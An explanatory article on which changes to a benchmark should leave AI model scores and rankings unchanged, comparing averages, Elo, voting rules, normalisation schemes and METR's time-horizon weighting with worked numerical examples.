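# Invariance requirements for evaluation metrics, and which common AI benchmarks violate them

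## What a benchmark score is and which changes it should ignore

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tests that researchers run on many models to compare them. The tests may be exam questions, programming problems or chores on a website. The public usually sees one number per model, or one ranked list. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) calls the steps that produce that number selection, scoring and aggregation. Someone picks the questions, a person or a program marks each answer, and a formula combines the marks.

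Suppose an editor pastes the same question into the test twice by mistake. No model has become better or worse at anything, so we would expect the ranking to stay the same, but with the most common formula it may change. An invariance requirement makes this expectation precise by specifying a change to the test that must leave the score, or at least the ranking, the same.

### Items, tasks and the score matrix

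An item is one question, prompt or task instance that receives its own score. A task is a named group of items, such as one subject of an exam-style benchmark. The score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per item or task. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call it the response matrix and say that every AI evaluation, however complex, ends up as one. Their matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns, and their matrix for WebArena, where models carry out chores on websites, has 14 rows and 812 columns. In agent benchmarks such as WebArena, a row usually represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that handles tools and retries, so the score partly reflects the scaffold. Cells can be empty. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, is 88.8% full because older models ran on earlier,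 smaller sets of problems.

A small invented matrix can illustrate most of the possible problems. Each of three models attempts four items ten times each, and each cell holds the share of attempts that succeeded. The first three items form the task "arithmetic", and the fourth is the only item in the task "translation".

| Model | Item 1 (addition) | Item 2 (fractions) | Item 3 (percentages) | Item 4 (translation) | Mean |
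|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.425 |

An aggregation rule turns a score matrix, or a set of votes, into one score per model or one ranking. The last column shows the simplest one, the micro-average, which is the mean over all items. The macro-average is the mean of the task means, and it gives A 0.50, B 0.65 and C 0.48. The two averages therefore produce different winners from the same twelve numbers. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that a uniform average over items implicitly values every item equally. Using the macro-average is also a choice, because it values every task equally.

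### Rules built on head-to-head comparisons

Some leaderboards start from wins and losses instead of marks. On an arena leaderboard, people read two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The most direct way to use these votes is pairwise voting, in which A beats B if more voters prefer A to B than B to A. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats metrics such as accuracy and response time as voters, and items can be voters too. In the invented matrix, A beats B on three items out of four, A beats C on three, and B beats C on all four, which gives the order A, B, C. Mean win rate condenses the same comparisons into one number per model, the share of rival models it beats on a task, averaged over tasks. If each item counts as a task, A gets 0.75, B 0.625 and C 0.125. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for position in each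 ranking, produces the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties.

The Elo rating comes from chess. Every player carries a number $r$, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the expected result:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, more if the result was a surprise. The formula assumes that only the rating gap affects the odds, and evaluators can test this assumption. *SocialGym* (2026), which ranks language models by having them play games against each other, refits each model's rating separately against the top three, the middle four and the bottom three models on its leaderboard. The ratings depend little on the choice of opponents.

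The Bradley–Terry model fits one strength $s$ per model to all the results at once, instead of updating after each match. The chance that A beats B is $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$, which is the Elo formula with $s = 10^{r/400}$. The fitted strengths make the observed results most probable, and they make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. (*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves a corresponding equality for Elo ratings fitted to batches of matches.) If each item in the invented matrix counts as one match between each pair of models, A wins six of its eight matches, B five and C one, and the fitted strengths are about 8.8, 5.8 and 1. On the Elo scale, A is then about 72 points above B, and B about 305 above C.

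### Score invariance and ranking invariance

Let $x$ be the input, a score matrix or a pile of votes, and let $f$ be the aggregation rule. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of changes to the input, such as "insert a copy of any one item". The rule is invariant under $\mathcal{T}$ if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } T \text{ in } \mathcal{T} \text{ and every input } x.$$

Invariance of the score means that the change leaves the score the same. Invariance of the ranking is weaker. It requires only that model $i$ rank above model $j$ after the change exactly when it did before.

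The invented matrix shows why the words "every input" matter. Adding a second copy of item 1 changes the means to 0.70, 0.62 and 0.44, so all three scores change but their order doesn't. Adding a second copy of item 4 instead changes them to 0.56, 0.64 and 0.46, which puts B in the lead. The mean therefore lacks even ranking invariance under copying, though someone who tried only item 1 would have missed this.

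Some changes preserve the ranking but not the scores. Adding an item that every model fails lowers each mean by a fifth, to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.34. With any matrix, such an item leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers every score that isn't already zero. This doesn't matter to someone choosing the best of three models, but someone who buys only models that score above 0.6 would now reject A.

Voting theorists normally define an aggregation rule for a fixed number of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that majority rule among two people is, strictly, a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. Similarly, copying an item turns a four-column matrix into a five-column one, so a requirement about copies constrains a family of functions, one for each size of matrix. If the change adds or removes a model, we compare only the models present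 both before and after. Some changes should alter the output in a corresponding way. If someone swaps the names of A and B throughout the table, their scores should swap too. Mathematicians call this equivariance and write it as $f(T(x)) = T(f(x))$.

### Where the requirements come from

The oldest source of invariance requirements is the theory of measurement. In the 1930s a British committee debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how much the numbers can change and still serve their purpose. Later writers call these changes permissible transformations.

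| Scale | Permissible transformation | Example | A statistic it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | football shirt numbers | number of cases |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | median |
| Interval | multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius temperature | mean |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive constant | length | coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) |

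Each scale also allows the statistics in the rows above it. Stevens's test for a statistic is invariance, meaning that a conclusion should not depend on which of several equally good sets of numbers someone used. An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the scale's zero is arbitrary (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*). Elo ratings also have an arbitrary zero, so adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction.

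A benchmark ranking can fail this test. Suppose the shares in the invented matrix are good evidence only of which model did better on an item, not of how much better. Replacing every share with its square root is then permissible, because it keeps the order within every column. The means become 0.782 for A and 0.790 for B, so B now leads instead of A.

Stevens conceded that taking means of ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and he asked for caution rather than a ban. Others rejected the principle itself, arguing that statistical procedures make assumptions about how numbers are distributed but not about what kind of scale they came from. *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) reviews this long dispute. Its most useful observation for benchmarks is that the exact wording of the question asked of the data determines which invariances the data need.

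A second set of requirements comes from voting theory, where they are called axioms. Gordienko and colleagues spell out how they apply to benchmarks. Each metric ranks the models on each dataset, and a "benchmark operator" combines these rankings into one, much as an election turns ballots into a result. Two of the basic axioms concern symmetry. Anonymity means that the result stays the same when voters swap ballots, and neutrality means that swapping two candidates' names on the ballots swaps them in the result too. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, satisfies both symmetries and responds positively to added support. Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is harder with three or more candidates.

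Axioms can have legitimate exceptions. A jury that needs a large majority to convict deliberately breaks neutrality because the law presumes innocence. Anonymity, the principle behind one person, one vote, is even easier to question when the voters are tests. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) note in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that nothing inherently requires a benchmark to treat its tasks equally, and that two tasks in the language-understanding suite GLUE are widely seen as similar. Perhaps those two tasks should share some of their weight.

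Balduzzi and colleagues, then at DeepMind, brought such ideas together for AI in 2018. They argue that an evaluation method should be invariant, continuous and interpretable. Invariance means that redundant copies of a model or task make no difference. Continuity means that small changes in the data have small effects. This matters in practice because real copies are rarely exact, and a guarantee that covers only exact copies can fail when a single answer differs. They admit that interpretability is hard to formalise, but take it to mean agreement with intuition in simple cases. Their own proposal, Nash averaging, derives the weights of models and tasks from a game.

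### Sample or list of skills

Balduzzi and colleagues also write that one "must have symmetries in mind to talk about invariance". Calling a score invariant requires specifying which changes should not affect it, and those depend on what the score is supposed to mean.

Whether doubling item 4 should put B ahead depends on how the items were chosen. If a firm drew five requests at random from its own logs and two were the same translation request, then translation is probably a good part of the firm's work, and B's lead is a real finding, as far as five requests can support one. If the items were instead meant to cover four skills with one item each, and two employees wrote the same translation question without noticing, then A should have kept its lead, because the duplicate came only from the employees' oversight.

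How often an item appears carries information if the benchmark is a sample of use, but not if it is a list of skills. Merging repeated items in a sample would therefore discard some of what the firm wanted to know. The exception is a repeat created by a paste error, which carries no information about use because it was not drawn from the logs.

Official guidance has begun to separate some of these meanings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions included. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, which is the sample reading. A claim about benchmark accuracy is safer but less interesting, because "we almost never care about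 those particular items" (Stanford AIMS Lab, *Validity*).

The skill-list reading also has a drawback, because someone must choose the weights once frequency no longer sets them. *FormInv* (2026), which tests whether models still solve mathematical problems after rewording, sorts its rewordings into eight families. None of the nine models it evaluates matches or beats all the others on every family, so whoever chooses which families to include in effect decides the ranking.

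### Noise, validity and gaming

A metric can meet an invariance requirement and still be very imprecise. The mean is invariant to the order of the columns, but with four items it can hardly separate A from B. Model A leads by 0.025, while the standard error of its scores (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items) is about 0.16. This formula suits the sample reading, and the choice of reading affects the verdict. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, mentions that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. More data would fix the imprecision but not a missing invariance, since a million more attempts at the five-column test would only give a more precise estimate of the ranking with the doubled item included.

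The two problems can be hard to distinguish in practice. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the noise in the rankings of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They found evidence of local dependence among the items, meaning that results on some items move together more than the models' general ability can explain. Near-copies would produce this pattern, but so could shared subject matter or a shared answer format.

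Validity, whether the score measures what its users think it measures, is a separate question. A rule that gives every model a score of zero is invariant under every change, but it is worthless. Truong and Koyejo warn of "reasoning" benchmarks that test only the recall of facts. No aggregation rule can fix that problem, because it lies in the columns the rule combines.

Symmetry also doesn't stop people from gaming a score, which means raising it without improving what it is supposed to measure. The Borda count treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, but a voter can still manipulate it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, with five ballots and four candidates, C beats A by ten points to nine. Then one voter who prefers A dishonestly moves C to the bottom of the ballot, C drops to eight, and A wins. Haupt and colleagues treat benchmarking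 as a game between people who want useful models and developers who decide where to put their effort. In their model, the damage depends on how well each item matches what people value, how easily developers can improve on it, and how much performance on it varies. A rule that is invariant to copies removes the reward for planting copies but doesn't change the reward for training on leaked answers.

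## Units, normalisation and the choice of average

No system gets faster when its clock shows seconds instead of minutes, so a change of unit shouldn't reorder a ranking. Invariance to rescaling means that multiplying every entry in one column of the score matrix by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. A stronger version also allows a new reference point, as in the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The result $x_{ij}$ of model $i$ on task $j$ then becomes

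$$a_j x_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j > 0,$$

with separate constants for each task, as Stevens's interval scales allow.

Ranking by arithmetic mean meets the stronger requirement for shifts but not for rescaling. Adding $b_j$ to a column changes every model's mean by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying the column by $a_j$ multiplies the task's weight in the mean by $a_j$, which can change the ranking. So when someone normalises a task's scores by subtracting a baseline and then dividing by a range, only the division can affect the ranking.

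### Time ratios and the geometric mean

Suppose system A takes 1 minute on one task and 10 on another, and system B takes 10 and 1. Evaluators often divide such times by those of a reference system. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean makes B look 5.05 times slower than A. With B as the reference, A looks 5.05 times slower than B. The geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers, is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.1} = 1$ with either reference.

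Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. It works because the geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

$$G\!\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}, \dots, \frac{x_n}{r_n}\right) = \frac{G(x_1, \dots, x_n)}{G(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The reference system's times $r$ give every system the same divisor, so they can't affect the order. Any average $M$ with this property must be the geometric mean, provided that it ignores the order of the tasks and returns $x$ when every entry is $x$. For two tasks the proof takes one line:

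$$M(x,y)^2 = M(x,y)\,M(y,x) = M(xy,xy) = xy$$

A 2026 benchmarking guide from Inria, the French computer science institute, still gives this advice and treats it as rather obvious.

The geometric mean does not represent a total, though. A third system that took 0.1 and 50 minutes would have a geometric mean of 2.2, against 3.2 for A and B, so it would rank first, but someone who ran both tasks would wait about 50 minutes instead of 11. When the tasks share a real unit and the user runs all of them, the sum matters, and there is no reason to allow a separate change of unit for each task.

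Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured the energy that 134 configurations of open-weight models used on seven benchmarks. In a plain sum, LiveCodeBench typically accounted for 25–29% of the total and the instruction-following test IFEval for 3–5%. Yang and Armour chose the geometric mean because changing the number of items in a benchmark then multiplies every configuration's result by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The two methods gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.985 to 0.995 (1 means an identical order), though someone budgeting for electricity would still want the sum.

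Zeros are a more awkward problem, because a single one makes the geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, replaces any value below $10^{-9}$ with $10^{-9}$. This barely affects the other scores, but the choice of floor strongly affects the score of any organisation with a zero. Under this floor, results of 1, 1 and 0 on three metrics give a mean of 0.001, which is worse than scoring 0.01 on all three. A floor of $10^{-3}$ would give 0.1 and reverse the order.

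With accuracies, the ranking by geometric mean also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Suppose model X has accuracies of 0.99 and 0.50 on two tasks, and model Y has 0.80 and 0.70. Y has the higher geometric mean accuracy (0.75 against 0.70), but X has the lower geometric mean error rate (0.07 against 0.24). The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way.

People often use the geometric mean for scores for a different reason, which is that it penalises uneven results. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that generate long videos, illustrates this with two sets of scores that each have an arithmetic mean of 0.6. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 also have a geometric mean of 0.6, but the geometric mean of 1, 0.75 and 0.05 is only 0.335. Whether strength in one area should make up for weakness in another depends on what users need, not on units.

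The choice of average may matter little in practice. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, uses the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which penalises low scores more than the geometric mean does. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper prints 50.6, apparently by mistake). Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places, although three places can matter a lot near the top of a ranking.

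### What an average of accuracies assumes

Averaging accuracies across tasks assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every task, which a shared range of 0 to 100% does not guarantee. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default for suites such as GLUE and MMLU, despite long-standing doubts about this assumption.

Tasks with equal weights can also have unequal influence. If models range from 20% to 80% on one task and from 70% to 72% on another, the first task almost entirely determines the ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that a mean gives more credit for progress on tasks where progress is easy. They show this by adding random labels to part of a task, which compresses the models' scores without changing which model is better, as a small $a_j$ would.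 Doing this to several tasks reordered the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so their results are worst cases rather than typical ones. Across seven benchmarks, they found more sensitivity where model rankings differed more from task to task. We should expect this, because if one model beats another on every task, no choice of positive weights can reverse their order.

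Units also affect how easily a benchmark can be gamed. A model that trails the leader by 2 points on a six-task average needs 12 more points in total to draw level, and they can all come from one task. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* proves that adding up the largest available gains first gives the smallest number of tasks a developer must target. Stretching one task's scale therefore makes that task a better target.

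### Subtracting the score for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still scores about $c$, which is one divided by the number of options. If it knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives the usual correction:

$$k = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

A model that can rule out some wrong options guesses better than blindly, so the formula overstates how many answers it knows.

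Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced this correction in version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks. (Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as archived.) Subtracting $c$ can't change a ranking by mean. Dividing by $1-c$ doubles the weight of a test with two options, raises that of a test with ten options by 11%, and leaves that of a test with free answers unchanged. The extra weight depends on the number of options, not on how hard the questions are, although a maintainer says in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that the method gives more weight to harder benchmarks.

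The procedure also sets any score below chance to zero, as the leaderboard team explained in *Raw results to normalized results* when Ilyasch2 asked how to reproduce the scores. This step alone reverses the ranking in Hugging Face's own example, where model A scores 0 on a free-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. The raw means put A ahead by 26 to 25. The full procedure gives A normalised scores of 0 and 4 and gives B 10 and 0, so B's mean is higher by 5 to 2. (The announcement gives slightly different subscores.) Without the cut-off, B would have −20 on the two-option test and A would lead by 2 to −5.

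The cut-off has a sensible purpose, since B's 40 may just be bad luck. But it leaves lucky scores unchanged, and A's 52 may be one of them. As a result, a model that always guesses on a two-option test with 100 questions would get about 4 corrected points on average.

The chance level used for normalisation can also be inaccurate. ekurtic, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, pointed out that about 17% of that benchmark's questions have between three and nine options, although the leaderboard assumed ten for all of them. The true chance level must lie between 10.2% and 14%, so the simplification changes the benchmark's weight by less than 5%. recojt, in *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, found that the leaderboard assumed five options for a reasoning test whose questions have two to five.

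The news article *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places between versions 1 and 2. Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks at the same time, so it is unknown how much of this movement the correction caused. The correction did change which benchmarks looked hardest, from MATH and MMLU-Pro on raw averages to MATH and GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions on which most models scored close to chance.

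### Z-scores and min-max scaling

Another approach takes the scale from the models' own results. A z-score subtracts the listed models' mean score on a task from a model's score and divides the result by their standard deviation. Min-max scaling gives the worst listed model 0 and the best 1, and places the others proportionally between them. Changing the unit or reference point doesn't affect either score, but both depend on which other models are listed.

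For example, in the invented matrix, A scores 0.8 in arithmetic and 0.2 in translation, while C scores 0.37 and 0.6. We then add a model D that scores 0 in arithmetic and 0.2 in translation, so it beats no other model on either task.

| Average over the two tasks | A, before D | C, before D | A, after D | C, after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Mean z-score | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
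| Mean min-max score | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

D widens the spread of scores in arithmetic, which shrinks A's advantage there after scaling. C then overtakes A under both z-scores and min-max scaling. Both methods also stretch tasks on which the models hardly differ, so a task where the differences are mostly noise can count as much as one that separates the models well.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses min-max scaling to compare ten models as data-science agents in four competitions. The competitions use different metrics, and lower is better for some of them, so averaging the raw scores would make no sense. Pinchuk acknowledges that the scaled scores depend on the observed range. In a competition to predict which bank customers will leave, the best result with a 20-minute limit was 0.928 and one weak model got 0.813. If 0.813 was the lowest result, a model with 0.920 would get 0.93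 after scaling, but the same model would get 0 if its own result were the lowest.

The main TML-bench leaderboard then takes each model's best scaled score across three time limits. On the bank task, MiniMax-M2.1 gets full marks for 0.9267 in four minutes, and GPT-OSS-120B gets full marks for 0.9280 in twenty. Each result was the best under its own time limit, so the scaling removes the difference between them.

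Fixed reference points would stop new entrants from changing old scores. In a contest based on Melting Pot, a set of games for several agents, the organisers scaled scores between reference agents' results. During the contest, AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* announced a correction to these reference points and predicted that the scores would change but the ranking would not. The ranking within a single game must stay the same, but the ranking by average score across games could change if the games' ranges changed by different factors.

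### Using only the rankings

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object that normalisation can't capture how hard a task is and is impractical for unbounded metrics. They discard the scores and keep only the order of the models on each task. Zhang and Hardt call such rules ordinal and rules that average the scores cardinal. The following table shows whether each change can alter the order of the models already listed.

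| Aggregation rule | New unit for one task | New reference point for one task | Any change that keeps the order on each task | New model on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | no | yes | no | yes |
| Geometric mean | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mean z-score or min-max score | yes | yes | no | no |
| Borda count | yes | yes | yes | no |

No reasonable rule for combining task scores can meet every requirement. Changing a task's unit and reference point can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. If a rule's comparison of two models doesn't depend on such changes or on other models' scores, it can depend only on which of the two wins each task, and Arrow's theorem then applies.

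Colombo and colleagues aim for the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the tasks' rankings. It is hard to compute, so they approximate it with the Borda count. In simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks. The ranking by mean score went badly wrong after 2 to 5 reversed tasks, depending on how far apart the systems were, while their most robust ordinal method withstood about 10. The mean did badly partly because the reversed tasks mostly had wider gaps between systems than the unreversed ones.

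Real leaderboards changed less. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the mean and the rank-based method put the same system first out of 15, but the system that was third by mean came sixth by ranks.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, offer eight voting rules for different purposes. Plurality counts first places, while the Threshold rule favours systems that are rarely last. On GLUE, some rules moved the human baseline up 13 places, to second, because people were best at several tasks. The rules also had drawbacks. Plurality left 25 ties in a list of 30 systems. Rofin and colleagues also started with two random systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often the order of the original pair changed. It changed about eight times on average with the Borda count and never with the mean.

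The main drawback of ordinal rules is that they ignore the size of differences. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that they can't distinguish a gap of 0.0001 from one of 1000. A model that leads by 0.1 points on two tasks and trails by 40 on a third wins under pairwise voting, even if its two leads are noise. Pairwise voting may also fail to produce a ranking, because three models can beat each other in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that also records speed and answer length.

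Discarding the sizes of score differences is easier to defend when the metrics have no common unit. A cardinal rule has to specify how much accuracy a second of waiting is worth, which arithmetic can't settle. When Rofin and colleagues ranked seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness, the best performer, DeBERTa, no longer came first. But ranks don't remove the need for weights. The unweighted Borda count favoured small, compressed models, largely because efficiency was counted as four separate criteria for every task: power, running time, processor use and estimated carbon emissions.

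## How a task is cut into items

Suppose a geometry exam has one question, worth one mark, that asks for both the area and the perimeter of a field. The examiner could instead have set two questions, one on each. Pupils know the same amount of geometry either way, so the choice shouldn't change who comes top. Splitting invariance requires that dividing a task into parts that together test the same thing leaves the aggregate unchanged.

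Most aggregates are weighted means, and for these we can derive what the requirement demands. Let a task have weight $w$, and let a model score $s$ on it. An editor divides the task into $k$ parts with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$, on which the model scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and leaves the rest of the benchmark alone. The total stays the same if

$$w s = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_k s_k.$$

This must hold for every model, including one that gets everything right. That model scores 1 on the whole and on each part, so $w = w_1 + \dots + w_k$. Dividing the first equation by $w$ then gives

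$$s = \frac{w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_k s_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}.$$

The weights of the parts must therefore add up to the weight of the original question, and the score on the original must equal the weighted mean of the scores on the parts. The exam can break both conditions. If the one-mark question about a field is split into two questions worth one mark each, fields count double in the total. A pupil who finds only the area gets no marks on the original question but one mark out of two on the pair.

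The requirement applies only if the parts test the same thing as the original question. If the second question contains the answer to the first, or shows pupils which steps to take, the divided exam is easier and the scores should change.

### Micro-average and macro-average

Suppose a benchmark has a large task with 100 items and a small one with 10. Model X gets 90% of the large task right and 50% of the small one, while model Y gets 80% and 90%. X answers 95 of the 110 items correctly and Y answers 89, so X leads by micro-average, 86.4% to 80.9%, but Y leads by macro-average, 85% to 70%.

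Now an editor divides the large task into equal parts, for example by sorting "history" into centuries. The micro-average stays the same, but the macro-average doesn't:

| Number of parts in the large task | Macro-average of X | Macro-average of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| 10 | 86.4 | 80.9 |

Splitting a task into equal parts changes the macro-average because each part counts as a full task, so together the parts count for more than the original task did. The distribution of correct answers among the parts has no effect, because the scores of equal parts always average to the score of the whole. With ten parts, every task has ten items, so the macro-average equals the micro-average.

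The micro-average ignores the boundaries between tasks, but it still depends on how each task is divided into items. Suppose each of the ten items in the small task consists of three sub-questions, and the editor starts marking these separately. If X's accuracy on the small task stays at 50% and Y's at 90%, X now has 105 correct answers out of 130 and Y has 107, so Y takes the lead.

A benchmark can avoid this problem by fixing each subject's weight before dividing the subject into parts, then splitting that weight among the parts. In the example, we would first average the parts of the large task, which returns X's score there to 90%, and then average the two tasks. Someone must still decide which level of the hierarchy carries the fixed weights. The number of items in each subject can determine this choice if the benchmark is a sample of real use, but not if it is a list of skills.

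### Bits per byte

Log loss, which developers often use to measure how well a language model predicts a text, passes the test almost perfectly. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that came next. Lower is better, and the unit is the bit if the logarithm is base 2.

Models read text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and different models cut the same text differently. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. Another cuts it into "un", with a probability of 1/2, and "happy", with a probability of 1/4 once "un" is there. The losses are 1 bit and 2 bits, which again make 3. The chain rule of probability guarantees this:

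$$-\log_2 P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Per-token perplexity is 2 raised to the mean number of bits per token. It is 8 for the first model and $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$ for the second, although both predict the word equally well. The second model looks better only because it spreads the same loss over more tokens.

Bits per byte divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes, a length that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. "Unhappy" takes seven bytes, so both models get 3/7, or 0.43. Bits per byte meets the two conditions above if each piece is weighted by its number of bytes. "Un" has 0.5 bits per byte with weight 2, "happy" has 0.4 with weight 5, and their weighted mean is 0.43.

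The loss still depends slightly on tokenisation, because a model can usually produce the same text through several token sequences. The first model might give a probability of 1/8 to "unhappy" as one token and another 1/32 to "un" followed by "happy". Its full probability for the word is then 5/32, a loss of 2.68 bits instead of 3. Evaluators normally count only the sequence that the model's own tokeniser produces, since the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. This overstates the loss somewhat, by an amount that varies between models. The error should be small if the training text was always split in the tokeniser's standard way, because the model then learns to give other splits little probability.

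### METR's time horizon

Tasks for agents can take a person seconds or days, so their makers have much more freedom in where to cut them into items. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses task length as its scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

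To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock. The length $t$ of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate where there are none. Each AI agent then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

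Here $p$ is the chance of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR fits each model separately, so one model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models are on the list.

According to METR's description of version 1.1, the suite has about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. They belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, each with between 1 and 20 members. One family, for instance, asks for crossword puzzles of various sizes. To keep large families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks in its family. The whole family then has weight

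$$n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}.$$

| Weight of each task | Family of 1 | Family of 4 | Family of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ (METR) | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| $1/n$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an editor cuts a task that is alone in its family into four, the pieces together have twice the original weight, or four times if the editor files them as separate families. A cut can also change the weights of other tasks. Cutting one member of a four-task family in two raises the family's weight from 2 to 2.24, but lowers the weight of each of the other three tasks from 0.50 to 0.45.

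If each task in a family of $n$ tasks had a weight of $1/n$, every family would have the same total weight. A family of 20 tasks would then count no more than a single task, although 20 results provide more evidence about a model than one, even if they are strongly correlated. Weights of $1/\sqrt{n}$ are a compromise between this and equal weights for all tasks, and they still limit the influence of near-copies. The 66 shortest tasks in the suite, which take people less than a minute each, form only five families. Their combined weight is at most about 18, compared with 66 if every task had a weight of 1.

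The choice of weights has had little effect in practice. Kwa and colleagues also tried equal weights and weights of $1/n$ and found their results largely robust, and METR found that dropping the family weights changes the horizons by less than 10%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from each model's overall success rate alone. The results are usually within 25% of the full method's, and METR thinks most of the difference comes from the weights. These figures apply to the suite as METR divided it into items, and the weights could matter more if the division were less even.

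### One long task or two short ones

Cutting a task into shorter items also changes the success rate that the curve predicts. The model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has a predicted 0.50 chance of completing a 60-minute task. For a 30-minute task, the chance is $1/(1+0.5) = 0.67$. If the 60-minute task is cut into two 30-minute halves with independent outcomes, the chance of completing both is $0.67^2 = 0.44$. With four 15-minute quarters it is 0.41, and it approaches 0.37 as the pieces get shorter.

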